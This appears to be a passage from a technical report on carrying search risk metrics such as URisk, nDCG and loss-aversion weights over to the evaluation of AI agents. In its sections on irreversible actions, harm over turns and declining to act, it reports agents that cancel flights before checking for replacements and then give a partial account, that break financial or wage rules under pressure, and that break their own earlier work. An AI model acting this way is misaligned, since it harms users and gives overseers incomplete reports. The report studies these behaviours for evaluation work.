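A search metric carries over to an agent only if its assumptions still hold. URisk needs a baseline that has done the same tasks, and nDCG assumes that someone reads the list from the top. Search metrics in general also assume that a system returns the same list for the same query and that a reader can skip a bad result. An agent may violate any of these assumptions.

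Baseline comparison carries over best, because a developer can usually run two versions of an agent on the same tasks. If an agent either passes or fails each task, a win is a task that only the new version passes, and a loss is one that only the baseline passes. URisk is the number of wins minus (1 + α) times the number of losses, all divided by the number of tasks. Researchers who study model updates call a loss a negative flip. Their negative flip rate ignores wins and divides the number of losses by the number of tasks the baseline passed.

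### Choosing a baseline

The previous version of an agent is the obvious baseline when people already depend on it. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared older and newer releases of small open models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the old models solved between 121 and 296, depending on the pair, and the new models failed 17 to 40 of those. Sheng and Lu hoped to predict such regressions so that a system could send those questions back to the old model, but the most useful warning sign differed between tasks and between updates. TREC participants in 2014 could also barely predict which topics a run would lose.

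Sometimes only one of the agent's tools changes. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced a keyword search engine with newer retrievers. On HotpotQA's 7,405 questions, one new retriever raised the number with a relevant passage in the top ten from 6,484 to 7,088, gaining 747 questions and losing 143. At α = 5, URisk is (747 − 6 × 143) / 7,405, or −0.015, so even this clear improvement scores below zero. Many HotpotQA questions need more than one passage. When every relevant passage had to be in the top ten, the losses rose from 2.2% to 13.7% of the old system's successes. A new retriever can therefore do more harm to an agent that needs several results together than scores based on one relevant passage usually suggest.

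Adding instructions can also make an agent fail tasks it could do without them. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) ran three agents on office tasks with and without libraries of skills. Over 18 comparisons, the skills produced 553 wins and 324 losses, and every library caused some losses. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 94 questions about financial documents, with libraries from three skill-writing tools.

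| Source of the library | Wins | Losses | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tool | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Tank and Nama's tool | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| OpenAI's tool | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The library with the most wins has the smallest net gain. Some losses occurred even though the agent never opened a skill. Tank and Nama suggest that the skills' short descriptions, which are always in the agent's instructions, were enough to change its behavior.

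For an agent that looks things up, the same model without retrieval is a useful baseline because it shows whether retrieval does more good than harm. In *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026), a model drafted an answer from memory and then revised it using retrieved passages. Across three setups, revision corrected 9.3% to 13.4% of the drafts and changed 3.1% to 3.3% from right to wrong. One draft correctly named Anne Boleyn as the second wife of Henry VIII. The retrieved passage supported that answer but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model switched to her. Reranking the keyword results with a second model raised the share of drafts corrected from 10.6% to 13.4%, but lowered the share made wrong only from 3.3% to 3.1%.

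This baseline also shows when retrieving bad documents is worse than retrieving none. In *RAGStress* (2026), five models answered 42.3% to 86.7% of questions correctly from memory and at least 98.6% with clean documents. Several systems scored lower than they had from memory when the documents' meaning was altered, for example by adding contradictions.

A human baseline makes sense when an agent is about to take over somebody's work. Creating one takes a lot of work, because people have to do the same tasks with the same information, and their results vary too. People's choices are also not always a safe standard. In the stock conversations, some users chose riskier stocks than their stated tolerance allowed, and an agent that copied them exactly would have had no losses relative to the human baseline.

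### When the baseline is unsafe

URisk measures changes from a baseline, so it can't detect a fault the baseline shares. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 1 for each task it completes safely and 0 for each task on which it does harm. If the agent and the baseline both do harm on the same task, their scores are equal and URisk records no loss.

| Task | Baseline | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|
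| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful tasks | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| URisk, α = 5 | | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Agent C does harm on the same three tasks as the baseline, so it has no losses and looks riskless at every α. Agent D avoids harm on those three tasks but does harm on one where the baseline did not. At α = 5 that one loss outweighs the three wins, so a developer who used URisk as a safety test would choose C.

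The comparison is still informative, but it isn't a safety rating. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares harmful answers from models with and without retrieval. When the retrieved documents lacked the harmful information, three of the models gave harmful answers about as often as they did without retrieval, or less often. Retrieval added little harm in those cases, but the models still gave harmful answers.

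With a perfectly safe baseline, an agent can never win and every task with a violation is a loss, so URisk is the share of those tasks times −(1 + α). Every α then ranks the agents in the same order, so it's simpler to report the violation rate. For safety, a fixed rule is a better standard than another agent. A baseline agent is more useful for finding which violations an update has introduced.

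### Discounts for language models and for first choices

People often stop reading a list early, but a language model receives all the retrieved passages at once. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) moved a single relevant passage down a list of irrelevant ones. nDCG fell at every step, but one small model answered best when the passage was near either end of the list and worst when it was in the middle.

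Language models are also bad at ignoring irrelevant passages. Trappolini and colleagues gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower when the irrelevant passages were likely to prompt a model to answer than when they were harmless, although nDCG would score the two lists the same.

Their alternative, Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG), drops the discount and charges for distracting passages. An evaluator first shows the model each passage alone with the question, and records the probability that it gives an answer instead of declining. For a relevant passage, this probability is its utility $u$. For an irrelevant passage, $u$ is minus the probability, since the model would be answering without support. The score for a list of $k$ passages is

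$$\text{UDCG} = \sigma\left(\frac{G - \gamma D}{k}\right)$$

where $G$ is the total utility of the relevant passages, $D$ is the total size of the negative utilities, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Trappolini and colleagues set γ to 1/3, so a distracting passage costs a third of what an equally convincing relevant passage earns.

Suppose the relevant passage has a utility of 0.9 and each of the four others has a utility of −0.1. The value in brackets is 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.15, and UDCG is 0.54. If the four others have utilities of −0.9 each, the value is 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06, and UDCG is 0.49. The two scores are close because, at this γ, UDCG can only range from 0.42 to 0.73. The narrow range doesn't matter for ranking lists, but it makes wins and losses in URisk much smaller with UDCG than with nDCG.

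To test UDCG, Trappolini and colleagues made ten random sets of five passages for each question and had a model answer from each set. They then checked how well the metric ranked sets that led to right answers above those that led to refusals, and refusals above wrong answers. They tested six models on five question-answering datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA, NoMIRACL and the biomedical BioASQ.

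They report that a trained version of UDCG, which learns a separate weight for each position, improves the correlation by 36%, or 10 points, over nDCG on average. The published correlations do average 0.54 for nDCG and 0.64 for the trained version, but that is an improvement of 18%. The formula above, which needs no training, also averages 0.64, so learning the position weights adds almost nothing. The results for Natural Questions, averaged over the six models, show where the gain comes from:

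| Score | Correlation with answer quality |
|---|---|
| nDCG | 0.52 |
| Share of relevant passages, with no discount | 0.55 |
| Adding how well the model can use each relevant passage | 0.58 |
| Adding the charge for distracting passages (UDCG) | 0.61 |

Dropping the discount accounts for only about a third of the improvement. Computing the utilities requires access to the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Question answering with a few passages is also very different from choosing tools or products, so UDCG still needs testing on those tasks.

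An agent that buys the first product on its own list needs yet another discount, with all the weight on the first position. The report's first example, a list with grades 1, 3 and 2, gets very different scores depending on who uses it:

| User of the list | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Person reading from the top | Usual discount | 0.82 |
| Language model reading all three | Equal | 1.00 |
| Agent that buys the first item | First position only | 0.33 |

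The choice also affects baseline comparisons. In Irankhah and Arif's tests, the new retrievers lost between 1.9% and 12.4% of the old system's successes when any relevant passage in the top ten counted as a success, and between 8.6% and 37.5% when only the top result counted. The old system has fewer successes to lose at the top position, so the two ranges are based on different sets of questions, but each is the relevant figure for users who read that many results. The same agent may need equal weights for the tools it reads about and all the weight on the one it calls.

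### Different results on the same task

A search engine usually returns the same list when it gets the same query twice. An agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with outcome consistency:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \text{mean of } (2p - 1)^2 \text{ over all tasks}$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs in which the agent passes a given task. They run each task five times, which allows these values for a single task:

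| Passes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the score is only meaningful alongside the success rate. Using five runs also overstates an agent's consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task has a true consistency of zero, but would score 0.20 on average over five runs. An evaluator can correct for this by multiplying the score by 5, subtracting 1 and dividing by 4.

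Search metrics measure variation across tasks, which is easy to confuse with variation between runs of the same task. Suppose two agents each pass 60% of their runs on five tasks. The steady agent always passes tasks 1 to 3 and always fails tasks 4 and 5. The erratic agent passes each task in three out of five runs.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
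| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation of success rates across tasks | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| CVaR of success rates, worst two tasks | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The steady agent scores better on outcome consistency, while the erratic one scores better under CVaR and a variance penalty. Rabanser and colleagues prefer the steady agent because a developer can find the tasks it fails and avoid giving it those tasks. But a user who needs task 4 is better off with the erratic agent if they can recognize a failure and easily try again.

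Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on web research and customer service, and found low outcome consistency throughout. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. A simpler explanation may be that smaller models have more tasks they fail on every attempt, which raises their consistency score.

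Newer models still vary a lot from run to run on long tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gave coding agents 69 tasks, four times each. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 17.8% of its runs and solved 24.6% of the tasks at least once. Gemini 4 Argon passed 10.1% of its runs but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once. On the tasks each model solved at least once, Fable succeeded in about 72% of runs and Argon in about 37%. A developer who can check the results and keep the best of four might choose Argon, but Fable is the better choice when the agent gets only one attempt.

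Variation between runs also produces false losses. If an evaluator compares the erratic agent with a copy of itself, running each once per task, about 24% of tasks will look like wins and 24% like losses by chance. At α = 5, URisk averages 0.24 − 6 × 0.24 = −1.20, although the two agents are identical. Averaging 48 runs of each agent per task would still give about −0.20.

Tank and Nama ran each task only once per condition, so an unknown share of their 324 losses is noise. The net gains are less affected, because false wins and false losses tend to cancel. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) has a stronger design, running each agent 48 times per task before and after the agent edits itself, with the same random seeds for both versions. Comparing the baseline with a second set of its own runs would also show how large a loss chance alone can produce.

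### Actions that nobody can undo

People can back out of a bad search result, but some agent mistakes can't be undone, such as sending a private file to the wrong person. A pass-or-fail score gives that mistake the same penalty as naming a folder badly.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, from R0 for calls that leave nothing to undo to R4 for the least reversible. In R1, the agent can restore the earlier state exactly. To do so, it needs a full record of that state and permission to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. R2 allows the restored state to differ slightly from the earlier one if the user has accepted the difference. Showing information to outsiders belongs in R4, because readers may still remember a message after it is deleted.

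Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools and put 115 in R4, more than half of the 203 outside R0. These are draft labels from a small company. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the drafts, and 67 were in a less reversible class than the draft.

Reversibility is separate from severity. A refundable purchase can leave someone short of rent money until the refund arrives, while an unnecessary thank-you note can't be unsent but does no harm. Undoing an action can also cause damage, as when an agent restores an old copy of a file and erases whatever a colleague has added since.

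Raising the loss weight α doesn't solve this problem, because α applies to any drop in score, whether or not the damage can be repaired. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that once an agent takes an action that has no exact inverse, better planning can't remove the burden of making up for it. Developers can reduce that burden only by changing the tools or the workflow, for example by adding a way to cancel or by leaving irreversible steps until last.

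The order of steps matters even when the final answer is honest. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw agents cancel a flight, discover that no suitable replacement existed, and then tell the user that the rebooking had failed. An evaluator who read only the last message might count this as a sensible refusal. To catch the error, evaluators have to check each action in the log and count irreversible mistakes separately.

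### Harm that builds over turns

An average over queries doesn't depend on the order of the queries. That makes sense for unrelated searches but not for an agent whose actions add up. If an agent may put at most 20% of a fund into one risky stock and buys 3% each day, each purchase looks small on its own, but the seventh brings the total to 21% and breaks the limit.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* tested eight models over 30 periods, with memory carried over from one period to the next. The performance target rose every ten periods, except in a control group that kept the original target. The table shows the average share of actions that broke the rule.

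| Test | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, rising target | 0% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Setting wages, rising target | 0% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Either test, fixed target | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every model would have had a perfect record if the test had stopped after ten periods. The control group rules out the passage of time as the cause of the violations. They began when no legal action could meet the target, so the experiment shows how agents behave when a goal and a rule conflict, not that they gradually forget their rules. Three models never paid less than the minimum wage, even in the last ten periods.

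Agents can also damage their own earlier work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of requests for the same software. For every model, the most common first failure was breaking something that already worked. Of the 1,251 places where this made an existing test fail, 1,111 involved a test from an earlier request in the same chain. Testing each request only on its own would have missed these failures. An evaluator has to repeat the earlier tests after every step, which in effect makes the agent's own past work the baseline.

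### Declining to act

Search metrics rarely have to score a refusal, because a search engine nearly always returns something. An agent's refusal may be the best response or a failure to do a simple job. If the agent is compared with a baseline on success, a refusal counts as the same size of loss as a harmful action.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* calculates its violation rate only from cases in which the agent acted, and lists the no-action rate separately. The counting rule can make a large difference. When users asked GLM-5 to set a wage below the legal minimum, it took no action in 71% of cases. Its violation rate is 17% if a refusal counts as compliance, 57% if refusals are left out, and 88% if they count as violations. (For another group of cases, with a no-action rate of 92%, the published rates are 6%, 33% and 94%. These can't all be right, since the last should equal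 the first plus the no-action rate.)

Leaving out refusals stops a model from looking safe just by doing nothing. But in the wage example, declining seems right, and GLM-5 gets no credit for it in the 57%. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evaluators should count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning lacks support and stops or asks a person for help.

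Both views are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on whether the evaluator knows which response was correct. In Liu and colleagues' test, the evaluator does know. The test has 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes acting right in the first and wrong in the second. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in the first task and declines in the second, so agents that always act or always refuse score zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right.

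Like other updates, teaching a system to decline can make it fail where it previously succeeded. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) adds refusals to a model that answers questions about images, and limits the share of previously correct answers that the refusals may replace. Baseline comparison works well here because it separates useful refusals from those that replace a good answer.

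### Designs, assumptions and verdicts

Pass-or-fail scoring makes two other measures, CVaR and the geometric mean, less informative. If an agent fails 10% of its tasks, its CVaR over the worst 5% is zero, and it stays zero if the failure rate drops to 6%. The geometric mean depends only on the failure rate and the floor value that replaces zeros. CVaR is useful when losses vary in size, as with amounts of money lost.

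| Design | What it requires | Verdict for agents |
|---|---|---|
| URisk | The same tasks on both versions, repeated runs and an acceptable baseline | Good for updates, unsuitable as a safety rating |
| TRisk | Independent tasks and losses that recur | Usable if each user or conversation counts once, but misses a single disaster |
| ZRisk and GeoRisk | A stable pool of comparable systems | Poor fit, since the pool affects the result |
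| Geometric mean | Graded scores above zero | Unsuitable for pass-or-fail tasks |
| Mean minus variance | Good surprises that are as unwelcome as bad ones | Poor fit |
| CVaR | Losses of different sizes and many tasks | Good for money lost or severity of harm |
| nDCG | A person who reads from the top | Good only for lists that people see |
| Score of the top result | An agent that acts on its first choice | Good for purchases and single tool calls |
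| UDCG | A model that reads every passage and reveals its probabilities | Promising for question answering, untested for products and tools |
| sNDCG | Safety labels that the agent can't influence | Use only with a violation rate |
| nDCGf | Trusted safety labels and a number for each harm | Good for short lists and for agents that may return nothing |
| Help and harm compatibility | An order of harm, and harmful items in each task | Good for lists that people see |
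| Violation rate | A clear rule for each action | Good if reports list refusals and irreversible violations separately |
| Outcome consistency | Several runs of each task | Useful next to the success rate |

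## How heavy should the penalty be?

Search researchers have never agreed on how much more a loss should count than a win. In *On The Pluses and Minuses of Risk*, Benham and colleagues collected the values of α from ten papers that used risk scores. The values ran from 1 to 20, so a loss counted 2 to 21 times as much as a win of the same size. Seven of the papers used α = 5 and six used α = 1, often reporting both. Benham and colleagues say these values reflect experimental caution more than any measurement of what users experience.

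The choice of penalty weight, α, can decide whether a run counts as an improvement. The Delaware run from the 2014 Web Track had gains over the Indri baseline that were about four times its losses, so it is a clear improvement at α = 1 or 2 but a failure at α = 5.

Benham and colleagues suggest α = 1 as a common reference point, which gives losses a weight of 1 + α = 2, twice that of wins. They take it from research on loss aversion by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people need to gain roughly twice as much money as they stand to lose before a gamble feels even. The "plus one" makes α easy to set incorrectly. Someone who sets α = 0.5 to make losses count half as much as wins actually makes them count 1.5 times as much. Benham and colleagues would drop the "plus one" and have researchers state the loss weight itself.

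### A curve that discounts small losses

With a fixed loss weight, several losses too small for users to notice can cost as much as one large one. Benham and colleagues therefore tried a curve that gives small changes little weight and large changes a lot. They fitted it to five points, chosen so that a loss of 1 costs 2, a win of 1 earns 1, and changes within the usual range earn or cost almost nothing:

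$$s(x) = 1.384x^3 - 0.517x^2 + 0.116x$$

Here $x$ is the change in score from the baseline. The formula gives these values:

| Size of the change | Value of a win | Cost of a loss | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 2.3 |
| 0.30 | 0.026 | 0.119 | 4.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.102 | 0.360 | 3.5 |
| 1.00 | 0.983 | 2.017 | 2.1 |

The curve now penalizes one loss of 0.30 more than twice as much as three losses of 0.10 combined. But as a side effect, it also makes the loss weight vary with the size of the change. The last column shows that the weight is close to 1 for tiny changes, rises above 4 for changes of around 0.30 and falls back to about 2 for the largest.

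GeoRisk ranked the eight leading runs of the 2012 Web Track in the same order with the curve as with a fixed weight of 2. That is a weak test, because GeoRisk mostly follows the mean score for these runs. Benham and colleagues also compared the rankings of all the runs submitted that year, using rank-biased overlap, where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.94 for GeoRisk and 0.90 for URisk, but only 0.32 for ZRisk.

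They found no evidence that a curve leads to different outcomes, and called for more work on how people perceive changes in search quality. That conclusion seems fair for ranking runs by URisk or GeoRisk, but less so for deciding whether to replace a baseline. Two of the eight runs, DFalah121A and QUTparaBline, had a net gain over the baseline at a fixed weight of 2 but a net loss under the curve.

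### Do searchers feel losses twice as strongly as gains?

A loss weight of 2 is well supported for choices in general. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.96, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10.

Other summaries give lower figures. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists an average of 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles, and 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from 33 studies of how consumers choose brands. Using a shopping agent is more like choosing a brand than gambling, so a weight of about 1.6 may suit such an agent better than 2.

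People also vary widely around the average. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 3,000 people in the US, with real money at stake. About half were loss tolerant, meaning that they accepted gambles that would lose them money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students and people in laboratories, had found that 70–90% were loss averse. A weight of 2 may therefore describe the typical participant in an experiment better than the typical user.

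Research on searchers supports part of the idea. *Investigating Reference Dependence Effects on User Search Interaction and Satisfaction* (2020) analyzed 1,840 search sessions and found that satisfaction depends on gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as the best or the latest result so far. It doesn't report how much more a loss counts. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Bounded Rationality Characteristics Research of Information Searching Based on the Prospect Theory*, found that finishing a search late hurts more than finishing early pleases. They also found that sensitivity declines with distance from the reference point, whereas in the curve above large changes count more than proportionally. Both shapes could be right, since one concerns time and the other the quality of results, but nobody has settled which fits a recommendation.

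The reference point in these studies also differs from the baseline in URisk. Chen, Liu and Sakai, in *A Reference-Dependent Model for Web Search Evaluation*, built a metric in which the user compares each result with those already seen on the page. The chance that a user at position $i$ goes on to the next result is

$$C(i) = \frac{1 + i - r_i}{2 + i - (r_i - r_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $r_i$ is the relevance of the current result and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the relevance of the reference, both from 0 to 1. At the third result, with a relevance of 0.5, the user continues with a probability of 0.78 if the reference was worthless and 0.64 if it was perfect. With a suitable reference point, metrics of this kind matched users' satisfaction better than most existing ones. But the formula contains no loss weight. Its designers appeal to loss aversion to explain why users stop, without measuring it.

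URisk compares a new system's list with the old system's list, which the user may never have seen. A regular customer might remember that the old shopping agent found the right cake, but a new customer has nothing to compare with. Loss aversion is therefore a better reason for a heavy penalty when a company updates a system people already use than when it compares two new agents.

Even a measured loss weight might not fit every part of the scale. In *5 − 4 ≠ 4 − 3*, Liu and Han examined 15,337 queries that users had rated for satisfaction from 1 to 5. In one month-long field study, the average differences in nDCG@10 between queries with neighboring ratings were:

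| Ratings compared | Difference in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 0.04 |
| 4 and 3 | 0.06 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.35 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.19 |

The same drop in nDCG can thus accompany a large change in satisfaction at one point and almost none at another. The pattern varied between studies, and the figures compare different queries, so they don't show how one person reacts when results get worse. Still, they make it unlikely that a constant weight can convert nDCG losses into lost satisfaction. *The Influence of Presentation and Performance on User Satisfaction* (Pathak, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2024) reports a similar result from 164 participants. nDCG predicted satisfaction well, but the relationship wasn't linear, and changing the layout could make users equally satisfied with better and worse lists.

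We can also measure the harm from a loss by how users behave. In 2011, a large search engine secretly gave about half of 2.2 million users a ranker that scored roughly 3 nDCG points lower. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, report that these users averaged 4.500 active days over a 47-day period, compared with 4.515 for the other users. The 0.3% difference is small but statistically significant.

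Song and colleagues tested only the worse ranker. To get a loss weight, the company would also have to test a ranker that was 3 points better. If that raised the number of active days by about 0.17%, losses would count twice as much as gains.

With AI, the ratio may also depend on how confident the system sounds. *Learning to Trust* (2026) estimated how quickly people revise their trust in an AI after each answer. When the AI was overconfident, the learning rate was 0.46 after a mistake and 0.29 after a correct answer, so mistakes had about 1.6 times the influence. In another condition, the rates were 0.14 and 0.51, so correct answers had more influence. If the aim is to predict trust, an agent that expresses uncertainty may therefore deserve a lighter penalty for the same mistake.

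So α = 1 is a sensible convention that would make papers easier to compare, but it is still a guess about how searchers experience worse results.

### Weights from costs and thresholds

A developer who knows what mistakes cost can set the penalty from those costs instead of relying on psychology. Suppose a good purchase by a shopping agent saves the customer $10 worth of time, and a bad one costs $30 to return. A bad purchase should then count three times as much as a good one.

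The same weight also tells the agent when to act. If the agent makes a good purchase with probability $p$, buying is worth $10p - 30(1-p)$ dollars on average, which is above zero only if $p$ is more than 0.75. We can turn this around and start from the probability. Someone who wants an agent to act only when its chance of being right is above $t$ implies a penalty of

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

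for each mistake, if a correct action earns 1 and doing nothing earns 0. At $t$ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. An agent that is right exactly 90% of the time would then earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as an agent that does nothing.

Medical researchers have used this arithmetic for years in decision-curve analysis. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is at least 10% in effect accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer. Researchers compare diagnostic tests over a range of such thresholds because reasonable doctors and patients prefer different ones.

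*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes that language-model benchmarks adopt the rule and state the threshold $t$ in each question's instructions. It suggests thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) Some national exams work this way or used to, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

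Leaving out the penalty sets its weight to zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong. On those nine, a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", so a model should always guess. This is the same as setting the confidence threshold for answering at zero, which few people would choose for an agent that spends their money.

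The threshold also makes α easier to interpret. Suppose an agent can give its own answer to each task or use the baseline's, and its own answer would bring a win or a loss of the same size. The last column shows how likely a win must be before the agent should give its own answer.

| α | Loss weight | Papers using it, out of ten | Chance of a win needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 75% |
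| 5 | 6 | 7 | 86% |
| 10 | 11 | 5 | 92% |
| 20 | 21 | 1 | 95% |

More people can say whether an 86% chance of improvement is enough to replace something that works than whether α should be 5 or 10.

Setting a threshold doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small open model to follow whatever threshold the user states. In an earlier attempt by other researchers, the model behaved the same at every threshold. The paper attributes this to the training method, which rescaled the rewards in each group of answers and so usually erased the difference between a small penalty and a large one.

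Their own version keeps that difference. When the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined increased from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the penalty, but 81% is below the 90% the user asked for. The calculation behind the penalty assumes that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right, and this one evidently overestimated it or didn't fully learn the rule.

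He and colleagues also point out that only the ratio of reward to penalty affects the decision. At a threshold of 0.9, rewards of 1 and −9 lead to the same choice as 0.1 and −0.9. But the scale matters when an evaluator averages over tasks with different thresholds. On the first scale, one mistake at a threshold of 0.9 cancels nine correct answers at 0.5. If the evaluator multiplies every reward by 1 − $t$, as on the second scale, the same mistake cancels fewer than two. An evaluator who mixes easy and dangerous tasks must therefore decide both how much each kind of task counts and how to penalize mistakes within it.

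Costs and thresholds work best when mistakes on a task are roughly alike. A travel agent might book the wrong seat or the wrong country, and one penalty can't fit both mistakes. If a company has a cost for every mistake, it can add up the costs instead of using a weight.

### Weights from experts and from tuning

When nobody can put a monetary value on mistakes, an evaluator can ask experts to set the penalties. For HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for judging the answers and gave each criterion positive or negative points. The penalty can then vary with the situation, so leaving out a warning can bring a small penalty in a conversation about sore muscles and a large one in a conversation about chest pain.

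Even when experts set the points, clear writing can offset a dangerous error. If an answer loses 8 points for a dangerous dose and earns 10 for clear explanations, it still gains 2 points overall. Experts also disagree, as the human auditor and the language models did about the risks of tools, so an evaluator should have several people set the points independently and publish how much their points differed.

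Kalai and colleagues doubt that the makers of language models would agree on penalties that reflect real harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They argue that a somewhat arbitrary threshold is acceptable if the instructions state it, since every model is then scored by the same known rule. That is fair for a contest between models, but it doesn't show which model a hospital should use, because the harm from errors there may not match the contest's penalty.

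A third method is to tune the weight on validation data. The developer tries many values of α and keeps the one whose scores best predict an outcome that matters, such as customer complaints. This is less objective than it looks, because the developer still has to choose which outcome to predict.

The experiment with the degraded search engine shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. On the first day, users with the worse ranker entered more queries per session than the others (3.66 against 3.57), because they had to try again. They also came back slightly more often for the first three days, and their number of sessions didn't drop significantly for almost two weeks. A developer who tuned α to predict queries per session would conclude that losses are beneficial, while one who tuned it to predict active days over seven weeks would give losses a substantial penalty. Song and colleagues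 ran a 47-day test that revealed the difference, but most developers of new agents don't have such a long test.

### The break-even weight

An evaluator can often avoid choosing a weight by calculating where the choice would start to matter. Take systems A and B from the first example, and suppose that B also improves on query 3, from 0.40 to 0.60. B now has wins of 0.90 and losses of 0.30, while A has wins of 0.40 and no losses. The two tie when

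$$0.90 - 0.30w = 0.40$$

where $w$ is the loss weight. The answer is 1.67. In general, the break-even weight is the difference between the two systems' wins divided by the difference between their losses. B has a second break-even weight against the baseline, 0.90 / 0.30 = 3, above which its losses outweigh its wins.

| Loss weight | Better system | B compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.67 | B | Better |
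| Between 1.67 and 3 | A | Better |
| Above 3 | A | Worse |

Anyone who thinks a loss is at least twice as bad as a win is good should choose A, and so should anyone who accepts the average of 1.96 from Brown and colleagues. The estimates for brand choice, 1.49 and 1.73, fall on either side of 1.67. A shop that relied on those estimates would have no clear winner, and whoever reports the results should tell the shop that.

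The exact weight often doesn't matter. In the tests of skill libraries for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the library from Anthropic's tool had 10 wins and 2 losses, and the one from OpenAI's had 12 wins and 7 losses. The two tie if a loss counts 0.4 times as much as a win, and Anthropic's scores higher at any greater weight. Almost nobody thinks a loss matters less than half as much as a win, so Anthropic's library is the better one on these results. Whether to use a library at all is less certain. Compared with the agent without skills, Anthropic's library breaks even at a weight of 5 and OpenAI's at 1.7, so at α = 5 both would score worse than no library.

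A break-even weight calculated from a few losses is imprecise. One more loss would lower the 5 to 3.3, and one fewer would raise it to 10. Evaluators should therefore give an interval, for example by redrawing the tasks at random and recalculating the weight each time. The weight also depends on how the underlying metric spaces its scores, and it counts losses of the same size equally, even if one of the two was a deleted customer database.

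For comparing more than two systems, a graph is clearer than a list of pairs. Each system's URisk falls along a straight line as the weight rises, and the lines cross at the break-even weights. The same method works for a penalty inside a ranking formula. In the earlier example, the deletion tool and the listing tool tie at λ = 0.067.

### Hard limits and risk budgets

With any finite penalty, enough usefulness can make up for a given amount of harm. Two alternatives are a hard limit, which forbids certain results outright, and a risk budget, which allows them up to a fixed rate. Three invented agents show how far apart the approaches can be:

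| Agent | Usefulness | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.80 | 4% |
| F | 0.75 | 0.5% |
| G | 0.60 | 0% |

If an evaluator subtracts the violation rate from usefulness with a weight of 1, E scores highest, at 0.76. With a violation budget of 1%, E is excluded and F is best. A hard limit leaves only G. A penalty would select G only at a weight above 30, where F's violation rate of 0.5% outweighs its advantage in usefulness.

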